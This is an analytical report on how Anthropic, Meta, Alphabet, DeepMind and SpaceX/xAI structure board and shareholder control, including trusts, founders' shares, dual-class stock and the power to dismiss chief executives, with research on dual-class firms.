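The tie-break rule was in Anthropic's certificate before the offering. The company had to amend that certificate to create the founders' share, so the rule remains only if the new version includes it. Without the rule, a tied motion fails. A 3–3 split would then block a release that needs the board's consent, but would not stop one that executives can approve themselves. If the rule remains, the chief executive can decide the outcome in both cases.

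A fourth trust-elected director would restore the trust's majority under either version. On 27 October, KSL named the same three outside directors and no fourth, but its report did not list the whole board. The trust could have prevented the problem by having a replacement ready, or Anthropic could have let the trust's remaining directors cast the missing vote until the seat was filled.

Even with a full board of seven present, the four directors elected by the trust would all have to vote for a motion to pass it against the other three. If one of the four hesitated, the trustees could replace that director, subject to the employees' check, but by then everyone would know about the dispute.

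### The founders' share

The second special class, Class F, consists of one share, held by a limited liability company called the Founder LLC. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the share carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything that shareholders decide, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose. It carries no right to profits.

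Members of the public buy Class A shares, whose holders split the remaining 49.9% of the votes no matter how many shares Anthropic issues. A motion that the founders supported would therefore pass even if every Class A shareholder opposed it. Anthropic warned buyers in the filing that they generally could not affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote".

Amazon, Google and other business partners form a third group of investors. They mainly hold Class N shares, which earn the same financial returns as Class A shares but carry a vote only if the law requires one. Class N shares usually become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

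The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes, so four of the seven can control them. If no majority agrees, the LLC generally has to divide its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. For example, if the founders deadlock over a board candidate with 60% of the Class A votes, the candidate also gets 60% of the Class F votes, and therefore 60% of the total. A serious split among the founders would thus leave the decision to the Class A holders, whom the structure usually excludes.

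The founders would keep some influence even then, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own about a tenth of the company, judging by Lichtenberg's report that 846.8 million shares make up about 5%. Their share of the Class A vote is larger, since Class N shares don't count toward it. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company. But they may still vote some shares they no longer own. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

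Ben Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since its founding and is often called a co-founder, is not a member of the LLC. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". Whatever the reason for leaving him out, seven members are less likely to deadlock than eight, who would need five votes for a decision and could split 4–4.

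Investors also lost a board seat in the offering. Holders of preferred shares, the kind that start-ups usually sell to venture capital firms, had chosen Razavi. Under earlier versions of the certificate, certain matters needed the approval of either the preferred shareholders' director or 61% of the board (five of seven directors), so the trust's four directors could not have decided them alone. The founders' Class F share now carries the right to fill the three seats that the trust does not control.

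The table gives the smallest number of people who can make each kind of decision. It assumes that every board seat is filled, that directors and trustees decide by simple majority, and that nobody invokes the employees' check.

| Decision | Who decides | Smallest number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive, with every director present | The board | 4 directors |
| Choose or replace the trust's four directors | The trust | 3 trustees |
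| Choose the other three directors | The Founder LLC | 4 founders |
| Sell the company | The board, then shareholders | 6 people: 4 directors and 4 founders, with the Amodeis counted once |

The number in the first row matches the number of directors who removed Altman in 2023. If only the trust's four directors attended a meeting, they would make a quorum, and three of them could pass a motion. A special meeting would still require fair notice to the other directors, who could attend and vote.

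As the last row shows, the two special shares together prevent a sale of Anthropic unless both the founders and the trust's directors agree. The board alone chooses the chief executive, however, and the founders' 50.1% doesn't count in that decision. On paper, Dario Amodei is therefore easier to remove than a founder whose votes elect the whole board.

Removing the chief executive from the board would be harder than dismissing him from his job. The trust can remove only the directors it elects, so he could remain a director for as long as the founders' share kept him there. He might also keep his vote in the LLC, depending on its rules for members who no longer work at the company. Altman lost his seat on OpenAI's board along with his job, but a dismissed chief executive at Anthropic could still attend meetings of the board that dismissed him, with his sister as chair.

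### As the founders leave

Dina reports that each founder can name successors in a confidential, ranked list. The list could keep the LLC working after a founder's sudden death or resignation, but because it is confidential, investors and the public cannot know who may inherit part of the controlling vote.

Without successors, each departure changes how many founders it takes to control the Class F share or to cause a deadlock.

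| Founders left in the LLC | Needed to control the share | Needed to cause a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

If one founder leaves, a decision still takes four votes, but three founders can now block it. Control changes little unless the group was already divided. A second departure would matter more, because three founders could then direct 50.1% of the votes, and Dario and Daniela Amodei would need only one other founder to agree.

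Power is most concentrated just before the structure ends, when three founders are left and any two of them control the share. If the Amodei siblings were two of the three, they could decide every shareholder vote and choose three directors even if the third founder disagreed.

When a fifth founder leaves, two remain. If the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days, the Class F share ends. The delay keeps one unexpected departure from ending the founders' control immediately and gives everyone time to prepare.

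At that point the Class A holders would choose three directors, and the trust would still choose four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The seven directors would also move to staggered three-year terms, probably in two groups of two and one of three.

The change would slow investors who wanted to replace the directors they elect. If each group included one of their three seats, replacing all three directors would take three annual elections, and the investors would still hold a minority of the board's seats.

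A staggered board could also weaken the trust. Delaware's default rule bars stockholders, including holders of a special class of stock, from removing directors on a staggered board early without cause. The trust would keep its power to remove directors at will only if Anthropic's certificate allowed it. Otherwise, if the trustees lost confidence in the directors they had elected, they might have to wait for those directors' terms to end.

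If the trust ended too, neither special share would remain, and the Class A holders would elect all seven directors. The staggered terms would delay a hostile buyer by about a year but not stop one. Later directors would still have a duty to follow what the filing calls "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", even if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. But no trustee could replace them if they neglected that duty.

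Whether the trust or the founders' share ends first matters more than how many founders leave. If the founders' share ends first, the trust holds most of the power. If the trust ends first, the Class F vote would presumably cover all seven seats, and four founders could choose the whole board. A chief executive with three allies among the founders would then be safe from dismissal while those allies stayed loyal.

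### Who can override the trust

That makes the rules for changing or ending the trust as important as its powers. The Class T share has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for its possible end. It says this plan will "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

The certificate in force before the offering protected the trust well. Its Class T share could become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. Loops found nothing in the certificate that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the separate agreement that governs the trust. That agreement was private, but loops presumed it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

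*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from before the offering, argued that Anthropic's shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that outsiders could not tell how easily. The trust is meant to resist shareholders, so it offers little protection if they can dissolve it for doing so.

On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, a different coalition could overrule the trust after the offering, made up of the founders and the employees. Four founders can deliver the Class F vote, so any protection for the trust would have to come from the employees' vote. If overruling the trust takes only a simple majority of employees, a popular chief executive could probably assemble one in a crisis. A requirement of, say, 80% would let a fairly small minority of the staff save the trust.

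This arrangement shuts out investors, which is an improvement if the worry is that investors will put profit before safety. But founders and employees also own a lot of stock, and the trust's directors are supposed to oversee their work. If the trust wanted to halt a project that most of the company believed in, the people it was trying to stop would have the power to override it.

A trust that nobody could override would be risky, because its members choose one another and a few bad appointments could make it careless or extreme. Somebody outside the trust should be able to correct that. Employees are a reasonable choice if the required majority is high enough, since they know the company well and many joined because of its mission. A regulator or a court would be more detached, as the attorneys general are at OpenAI.

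### Protection from investors and takeovers

In its filing, Anthropic defends the founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, 2026). Without special votes, the founders would lose influence every time Anthropic sold shares, and it may have to sell many more. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Because new stock cannot dilute the Class F share, the company can raise money without giving investors a say over how fast it builds or releases models.

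The other main argument is protection from a hostile takeover. Anthropic has long worried about authoritarian governments or other dangerous groups gaining control of advanced AI. A buyer of every Class A share would hold 49.9% of the votes but could not elect any directors as long as the founders agreed with one another.

The trust already provides most of that protection. Even without the Class F share, the same buyer could elect only three of seven directors. The founders' share adds protection for the trust itself. If shareholders with a large enough majority can dissolve the trust, the founders' 50.1% prevents a buyer from acquiring that majority on the open market.

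That reasoning would also support a narrower share that could block a takeover or the end of the trust but gave the founders no power to choose directors. Anthropic chose a broader one, so the case for it depends partly on confidence in seven particular people. Popular AI acknowledges that founder control could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but warns that it leaves decisions about safety and acceptable uses of Claude to a small group whose judgment may shape the product for years.

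Critics quoted by Kahn object that public shareholders will have little say over the company's direction. That is a real disadvantage, but the shareholders knew about it when they bought. People who hold no shares and could be harmed by a dangerous release have a stronger complaint if the founders' judgment turns out to be poor, because they never agreed to the arrangement. The trust is their main protection inside the company.

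### Doubts about the trustees

Anthropic says in its filing that it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four current trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics, and none made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety one.

Their backgrounds may still suit the job. Trustees mostly choose directors and give advice, so judging people may matter more than judging models. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. According to Anthropic, when Cuéllar joined, Shah said the trust needed people who understood AI's effects on geopolitical competition.

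But the trust's choice of directors has not made up for the gap. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, and Liddell, a former White House official. Under Delaware's default rules, a committee of two can act only if both members agree. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, includes two AI researchers, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Anthropic's outside directors may have to rely on Dario Amodei, a former AI researcher, to interpret the evidence they are supposed to use to judge him. Appointing an AI safety researcher to the vacant seat on the board or the trust would answer much of this criticism.

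Cuéllar's move raises a doubt about the trustees' independence. As Anthropic points out, they hold no equity in the company, so they gain nothing directly from a higher share price. But the prospect of a well-paid job there could influence them just as much. There is no evidence that it affected Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee, but requiring trustees to wait a year or two before joining Anthropic would remove the doubt.

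Outsiders have also had trouble checking the trust's rules, and for about three years the public had to rely on the company's account of how much power the trust had. As of 7 October 2026, the agreement governing the trust was still private, as was a separate voting agreement that the trust had apparently signed. Loops thought the voting agreement might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways, and urged Anthropic to publish both documents immediately rather than wait for the offering.

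Anthropic has given the trustees one public outlet, a closing commentary in its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, and plans to publish such a report every year. The commentary would be more useful if the trustees also reported how they voted and whether they had ever opposed management.

Even clear legal powers might fail under pressure. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites OpenAI as proof that control on paper can differ from control in practice, and notes that the trust would have to act against people with enormous financial incentives. Those incentives have grown. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports Anthropic's estimate that it will keep about $117 billion, after fees and expenses, from the IPO and a concurrent private share sale. Google bought about $10 billion of stock, and Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers to lend Anthropic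 money to pay for it, bought about $1 billion.

Amazon and Google cannot vote their Class N shares in a board election, but Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI either. Google could still provide Anthropic with another $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions. Before dismissing Dario Amodei, the directors elected by the trust would need to know whether Anthropic would still receive that money and its supply of computing equipment.

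## Meta and Alphabet: boards under founders who hold most of the votes

Meta has twelve directors, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, has ten. Both boards are larger than Anthropic's, and most of their members are independent. But Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect or remove every Meta director, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together can do the same at Alphabet. Board size therefore has little effect on how many people it takes to change either company's course.

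### Two boards and five classes of stock

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, lists eleven independent directors. The twelfth director is Zuckerberg, the founder, chairman and chief executive. The board had fourteen seats until May 2026, when two directors retired.

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists seven independent directors. The other three directors are Page and Brin, who founded Google, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford University, chairs the board.

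At both companies, Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. Alphabet also has Class C shares, which carry none. Zuckerberg holds 99.8% of Meta's Class B shares, and Page and Brin together hold 89% of Alphabet's.

| | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | 12 | 10 |
| Independent directors | 11 | 7 |
| Chair | Zuckerberg | Hennessy |
| Founders' share of the votes | 60.8% | 52.7% (Page 27.4%, Brin 25.3%) |
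| Votes needed to dismiss the chief executive, by default and with every director present | 7 | 6 |
| Fewest shareholders who can elect the whole board | 1 | 2 |

Shares with ten votes each let a founder control a company while owning little of it. If one person owns all the ten-vote shares and everyone else's shares carry one vote each, that person has a majority of the votes with just over one-eleventh of the shares, or 9.1%. Zuckerberg owns about 13.5% of Meta, so he could sell almost a third of his stake and keep control, as long as the shares he sold became one-vote shares.

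Alphabet also protects its founders' control by paying employees and directors in Class C stock, which doesn't reduce Page's and Brin's share of the votes. In 2026 the board asked shareholders to approve another 200 million Class C shares for this purpose. Anthropic's Class F share gives its founders even stronger protection because its 50.1% of the votes never shrinks.

Unlike Meta, Alphabet has no single founder with a majority of the votes. If Page and Brin disagreed, the other shareholders, who hold 47.3%, would decide the outcome. Page would need slightly less than half of their votes to win, and Brin slightly more than half. Alphabet's chief executive, unlike Meta's, is also not a controlling shareholder. Pichai has less than 1% of the votes, and six directors could dismiss him and expect the decision to last if the founders accepted it.

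### What other shareholders can do

In April 2026, Meta had 2,196 million Class A shares, with one vote each, and 342 million Class B shares, with ten votes each. If every Class A holder opposed a director and every Class B holder supported them, the director would win by about 3,424 million votes to 2,196 million.

The results of Meta's annual meeting on 27 May 2026 show how much those extra votes matter. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives only the totals, but Zuckerberg owns nearly all the Class B shares, so those shares' votes probably followed the board's recommendations. Subtracting them from the totals gives an estimate of how everyone else voted.

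| Question | Support, all votes | Estimated support, Class A only |
|---|---|---|
| Move to one vote per share | 26% | 85% |
| Publish results by share class | 20% | 65% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 10% | 33% |
| Assess AI chatbots' effect on data protection | 7% | 21% |
| Elect Zuckerberg as a director | 94% | 79% |
| Elect John Elkann as a director | 83% | 44% |

A pension plan of the investment firm NorthStar Asset Management proposed the change to one vote per share and suggested phasing it in over seven years, according to Boardroom Alpha, a corporate data service. The supporting statement, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, blamed the existing structure for governance failures that had led to regulatory penalties and sharp falls in the share price. Meta's board replied that the structure lets it focus on the long term.

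Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor and chairs Ferrari and the carmaker Stellantis, was elected even though most Class A votes seem to have gone against him. He attended less than 75% of his board and committee meetings in 2025, which may explain the opposition. At a company with one vote per share, a result like that would pressure a director to resign.

In a document from ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, the Illinois State Treasurer argued for publishing vote results by share class, because share ownership tables do not show how each class voted. Meta's board called this additional disclosure unnecessary. Publishing the results by class would not change the outcome of any vote, but directors would find it harder to overlook a figure like 85% if the company had to disclose it.

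All ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet failed in the vote on 5 June 2026, including one for equal voting. Page and Brin together could defeat any of them without other shareholders' votes. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a director needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, so nobody can win a seat if both founders oppose them.

Meta's directors have the legal power to dismiss Zuckerberg. Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, can call a special meeting, and the independent directors meet without management at every regular board meeting. Seven votes would be enough to dismiss him under Delaware's default rules. But Zuckerberg would keep his shares and, unless Meta's certificate of incorporation prevents it, could use them to replace the directors by written consent the same day. The new board could then reappoint him, so a dismissal would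 probably last only if he accepted it.

Some directors also have business ties to the company. Before declaring eleven directors independent, Meta's board considered relationships involving eight of them. Six of the eight are senior executives of companies that buy advertising from Meta, and Kimmitt works for a law firm that advises Meta, although he has no part in that work. Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee that nominates directors, was once chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation. Most of these ties probably influence directors less than Zuckerberg's power to decide every year whether they keep their seats.

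### Meta's superintelligence laboratory

In 2025, Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs to develop AI that would surpass human abilities. By April 2026 the lab had released its first model, and Zuckerberg said in Meta's quarterly results (2026) that the company was on track to bring "personal superintelligence to billions of people".

Much less is public about what the directors contributed. In a letter to shareholders in the proxy statement, Kimmitt wrote that the board had actively overseen Meta's AI strategy, including its spending on key talent, its most advanced models and its data centres. He did not say whether the directors had voted on the new laboratory, disagreed about it or changed any part of the plan. The oversight he described could range from listening to presentations to approving each large commitment.

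Meta's board created a risk and strategy committee in June 2025 to review new technology and lines of business, and the committee met twice that year. Its four members are the technology investors Charles Songhurst and Marc Andreessen, the former energy trader John Arnold, and Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship. None of the board's twelve directors has made a career in AI research. The full board kept responsibility for strategic risk and met eight times in 2025, so it may have discussed the AI laboratory more often than the committee did.

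Some important decisions may not have needed the board. As of April 2026, Meta let any one of three people approve stock awards for employees below the most senior level. Two of the three, the chief financial officer and the chief legal officer, are executives. Either could approve the shares Meta offers a sought-after researcher, unless the committee that delegated this power has set limits.

Two directors also had interests in Meta's AI investments. In 2025, Meta bought WaveForms AI, a start-up partly owned by Andreessen's venture capital firm. It also invested in partnerships run by NFDG, another venture firm, including one in which director Patrick Collison had a stake. The board concluded that neither relationship affected the director's independence.

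A third director, Dina Powell McCormick, joined Meta's board in 2025 and left that December. In 2026 she became the company's president and vice chairman, and she now helps lead the group responsible for its computing infrastructure. Her move from the board to management raises the same doubt about independence as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to its management.

The audit and privacy committee oversees legal compliance for Meta's generative AI products, but Meta does not list stopping a release among the committee's main duties. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release. If Zuckerberg decided to close the laboratory, or to release a model that its researchers thought unsafe, the other directors could object, but they would depend on his votes to keep their seats.

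### DeepMind's attempt to become more independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure and an oversight board that Google would not control, but the attempt failed in 2021. In 2023, Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind.

DeepMind's leaders wanted the change because a parent company that owns all the shares in a subsidiary can normally replace its directors whenever it likes. Even if DeepMind had had a board of fifteen eminent scientists, Google could have overruled them by replacing them. An oversight board that only gave advice would have been even weaker, since Google could have ignored it.

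To be independent, DeepMind would have needed an outside body with rights that Google could not take back, like those the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust hold through their special shares. But Anthropic created its trust while it was still raising money, when investors who disliked the terms could decline to invest. DeepMind was asking its existing owner to give up control and, unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, had no regulator supporting it.

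Even special shares might not have been enough, because DeepMind relied on its parent for money and computing power, much as OpenAI relied on Microsoft in 2023. Google also had reasonable grounds to refuse, since it paid for the laboratory's work and could have been held responsible for any harm the work caused.

Google DeepMind has no seat of its own on Alphabet's board. Its head, Demis Hassabis, is neither a director nor one of the executive officers listed in the 2026 proxy statement. Any safety commitment he makes can last only as long as Alphabet's management supports it, and Page and Brin can replace the board that chooses the management.

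Alphabet's directors opposed a 2026 shareholder proposal for more formal board oversight of AI. They argued that the whole board is already responsible for AI risks and has exceptional technical knowledge. This argument is stronger at Alphabet than it would be at Meta, since Hennessy has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Page, Brin and Pichai have all led technology businesses. But Page, Brin and Pichai are also the people whose decisions the board would be overseeing.

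### What happens at dual-class companies

Founder control through special shares has become much more common. In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) counted 90 operating companies that listed their shares in the United States in 2025, of which 37 (41%) had more than one class of stock. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. From 1980 to 2025, the overall proportion was about 10%. SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls through shares that carry ten votes each, also listed with more than one class of stock in June 2026.

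*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that researchers still do not know whether dual-class stock raises or lowers a company's value.

In 2010, Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick published the first comprehensive study of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders at these companies held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the rights to profits. Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with its assets, was generally lower where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their financial stake was wider. Among the dual-class companies, it was higher where insiders owned more of the business.

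These patterns could arise because companies with particular problems choose dual-class stock. When Gompers and colleagues tried to correct for this, the link between votes and value almost disappeared, but the link between ownership and value mostly remained. Adams and Ferreira doubted the correction, which relied partly on whether a company bore a person's name. Such a name often indicates a founding family, which could affect the company's value directly. Many companies in the sample were family or media businesses, so the results may be a poor guide to AI companies.

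A company's age seems to matter more. In 2024, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared 563 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with similar single-class companies. At the end of their listing year, the dual-class companies had an average Tobin's Q of 3.20, against 2.81 for the others. They kept an advantage through the sixth year, but from the seventh year their Q was about 0.2 lower.

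The early advantage appeared only at companies with a founder younger than 49 in a top position. The later disadvantage was concentrated at companies where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of ownership had widened. On average, that gap grew from 15 to 23 percentage points over eight years as insiders' stakes shrank. At Meta and Alphabet, it is now about 47 points.

A wide gap between founders' votes and their ownership could matter for AI spending because Meta and Alphabet are making very large investments in data centres. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie studied 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003. Where insiders had more votes relative to their ownership, large capital investments added less to shareholders' wealth and investors reacted worse to acquisitions. But the researchers did not separate the effect of having many votes from the effect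 of owning few shares, so the problem may be a founder's small financial stake rather than voting power.

E. Han Kim and Roni Michaely followed 920 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015 and also found that the benefits faded. Share prices rose by 4.4% when companies that had been listed for more than about twelve years announced that they would merge their share classes, but there was no gain at younger companies. Meta has been listed for 14 years and Google for 22, so both are old enough for the finding to apply, although few companies in the sample were nearly as large or successful.

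Ritter's figures on returns look much better for founders. He measured what investors earned over three years if they bought at the end of the first day of trading.

| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Return compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
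| Other industries, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other industries, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

The large difference among technology companies does not show that extra votes caused the higher returns. Investors are more willing to accept weak voting rights from a company they expect to succeed, so the most promising founders can demand the most control. Three years is also too short to capture the decline that Cremers and colleagues found starting in the seventh year.

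Adams and Ferreira looked at whether chief executives of dual-class companies stay longer, using 3,290 American listings from 2000 to 2025. Over the first ten years, the chief executive at the time of listing could expect to stay 6.2 years at a dual-class company and 6.5 years at others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Founders stayed about a year longer than other chief executives whatever the share structure. The two types of company also had boards of similar size, with similar proportions of outside directors.

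These averages are only moderately reassuring about Meta. They combine chief executives who leave willingly with those the board removes, whereas the risk with dual-class stock is that a founder who should go will refuse. Zuckerberg's tenure is also unusual, since only 13 founders in the researchers' data were still chief executive 13 years after a dual-class listing.

### The case for founders and the case for a time limit

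Thomas Chemmanur and Yawen Jiao made one argument for founder control in a 2012 model. A founder can choose a project that shows results quickly or a more valuable one that looks disappointing at first. Outsiders cannot tell how able the founder is, so under one vote per share they may replace the founder if early results disappoint. A founder who expects this will choose the quicker project. Extra votes for the founder remove this pressure, but they also protect a founder who is lazy or wrong.

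Google's purchase of DeepMind fits the optimistic side of the model, in which founder control makes long-term investments easier. Google bought the laboratory almost nine years before ChatGPT's release, when such research promised little immediate profit. Nobody can know whether Google would have been less patient if its shares had carried equal votes.

The other main benefit is continuity. When Pichai replaced Page as chief executive in 2019, both founders kept their board seats and their votes. Alphabet changed its leader without risking a takeover or a fight among shareholders. A new chief executive who wanted to abandon the company's long-term research would have needed the founders' consent.

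The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accept that founder control can be useful at first, but argue that it should end after a fixed time. A founder who was the best person to lead a young company may be the wrong one 15 years later, when the technology and the business have changed. The founder may also have sold shares by then, and so would lose less from a mistake. Because founders benefit personally from control, they will often keep it after it has stopped helping the company.

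Only about 18% of the companies that Cremers and colleagues studied merged their share classes within nine years of listing. Two-thirds of the companies that Kim and Michaely studied had some rule for ending their separate share classes, but most of those rules depended on the founder selling or transferring shares, which a founder can avoid doing.

A fixed date could arrive in the middle of a crisis, and a hostile buyer could plan for it years ahead. It might also persuade some founders to keep their companies private, where the public would learn even less about them. Kim and Michaely suggested regular votes by the holders of ordinary shares, which would let a founder who still had their confidence stay in control. Judging by the 2026 results, Zuckerberg might win such a vote on his leadership but lose one on his special shares.

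A time limit on the founders' extra votes would help investors who worry about waste more than people who worry about AI safety, because it would transfer power to the Class A shareholders. Those shareholders might remove a founder whose spending on AI produced poor returns, but they have shown little sign that they would restrain one whose products were profitable and risky. At Meta, they appear to have rejected the proposal on AI data by two to one and the one on chatbots by almost four to one.

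The transfer would also be slow. Meta's directors now face election every year, and Zuckerberg's votes decide the result. If the Class B shares fall below half of the total vote, the board will automatically become staggered, with three-year terms, and the existing directors will decide who serves in which group. With twelve seats, ordinary shareholders would normally need two annual elections to replace a majority of the directors Zuckerberg had chosen.

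## xAI and SpaceX: an AI lab controlled by one person

SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company, has owned xAI, the laboratory behind the Grok chatbot, since February 2026. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Elon Musk. Only the holders of one class of shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he owns more than 90% of that class. Meta's directors, by contrast, could dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, although he could replace all of them the same day.

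### From benefit corporation to part of SpaceX

Musk started xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Anthropic's, with the stated aim of "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported that Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess that impact every year and to publish a report. Experts later noted that xAI had never published one.

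xAI gave up the status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. A company normally needs the approval of its directors and then its shareholders for such a change. How xAI's directors voted is not public. A year later, Musk's own lawyer was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI, which suggests that few people knew about the decision.

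The status probably restrained xAI very little, since Musk could have replaced any director who insisted on it. But it gave directors a legal reason to object to profitable but harmful decisions. They lost that reason about a year after xAI began.

In March 2025 xAI bought X (formerly Twitter), and in February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI. Mergers normally need the consent of both boards and of the acquired company's shareholders. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both deals as "between entities under common control", an accounting term meaning that the same person controlled the buyer and the seller. Therefore, only Musk's agreement was essential, and little is known about what the other directors did.

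At least one SpaceX director had a large interest in xAI's future. Antonio Gracias runs the investment firm Valor, which leases computing equipment to xAI. The three leases disclosed in SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a later version of the offering document, total about $20 billion over their terms. If Gracias voted on SpaceX's purchase of xAI, he had a conflict of interest, because xAI owed his own firm billions of dollars.

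### A board that cannot dismiss its chief executive

SpaceX had eight directors when it sold shares to the public in June 2026. Holders of Class B shares elect 51% of the board, rounded up, which gives them five seats on a board of eight or nine. All voting shareholders together elect the rest.

| Who elects them | Directors at the time of the offering |
|---|---|
| Class B holders alone | Elon Musk, Gwynne Shotwell, Antonio Gracias, Donald Harrison, Luke Nosek |
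| Class A and Class B holders together | Ira Ehrenpreis, Randy Glein, Steve Jurvetson |

Shotwell is SpaceX's president. Roelof Botha, a former head of the venture capital firm Sequoia, joined the board as its ninth member on 16 June (Gibson, *Roelof Botha joins SpaceX board*, 2026). Harrison, a Google executive, gave notice on 4 November that he was resigning, though not over any disagreement (Nieuws.nl, *SpaceX-bestuurslid vertrekt na Amerikaanse midterms*, 2026).

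At Anthropic, the trust lost its majority on the board when one seat became empty. Harrison's departure matters much less, because Musk can fill the seat himself in writing, without a meeting or notice. He can replace every other director the same way.

Class A shares carry one vote and Class B shares carry ten. Musk expected to hold about 82% of the votes after the offering. He owns about 46% of the shares, including 1.3 billion restricted shares that he can already vote but will keep only if he meets performance targets and other conditions. The restricted shares carry about a fifth of all the votes, but without them he would still have 78% of the remaining votes.

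The rule on removing Musk goes further than ordinary founder control. In a Reuters report by Wang and Binnie, Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School called it "not common", because boards usually decide whether to remove a chief executive, and controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board. Dismissing the chief executive at a full board meeting takes four directors at Anthropic, probably six at OpenAI and seven at Meta, while SpaceX's board cannot dismiss Musk even by a unanimous vote.

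If Meta's directors dismissed Zuckerberg, employees, investors and regulators would learn that the board had lost confidence in him, even if he reversed the dismissal within hours. SpaceX's directors could show the same loss of confidence in Musk only by resigning or speaking out.

SpaceX judged five of the original eight directors independent, including Ehrenpreis, who also sits on the board of Musk's car company, Tesla. Jurvetson, another of the five, spent 11 years on Tesla's board, and Nosek co-founded PayPal, as Musk did. None of the directors has made a career in AI research, though Nosek was on DeepMind's board before Google bought it. The board planned two committees for the offering, one for audit and one for pay and nominations, but no counterpart to OpenAI's safety committee.

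### Texas law and the right to sue

When one person controls the votes, a lawsuit is often the only way for other shareholders to challenge a decision. Delaware courts, for example, undid Alex Bäcker's takeover of QLess. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas law lets listed companies make such lawsuits much harder to bring.

If SpaceX overpaid for another of Musk's businesses, shareholders would normally bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf to recover its losses. But SpaceX's bylaws require them to first own 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Smaller investors can combine their holdings to reach 3%. Of the shareholders whose stakes SpaceX disclosed, only Musk and the funds run by Gracias held that much on their own.

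Shareholders who meet that requirement must prove that a director or executive breached a duty through fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law. An unfair price alone would not be enough. Shareholders must also sue in the Texas Business Court, which opened in 2024, and cannot have a jury trial or bring a class action. If another court refuses to transfer a case there, the dispute goes to arbitration.

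In TechCrunch's *Forget ‘TechnoKing’* (2026), the law professor Ann Lipton said that in most cases "there isn't going to be a lawsuit." In Delaware, by contrast, she said founders could have extra votes but had to accept closer supervision by the courts. Some of the Texas restrictions may not survive a legal challenge. A federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another company, but SpaceX warned investors that courts might refuse to enforce its rules on arbitration and class actions.

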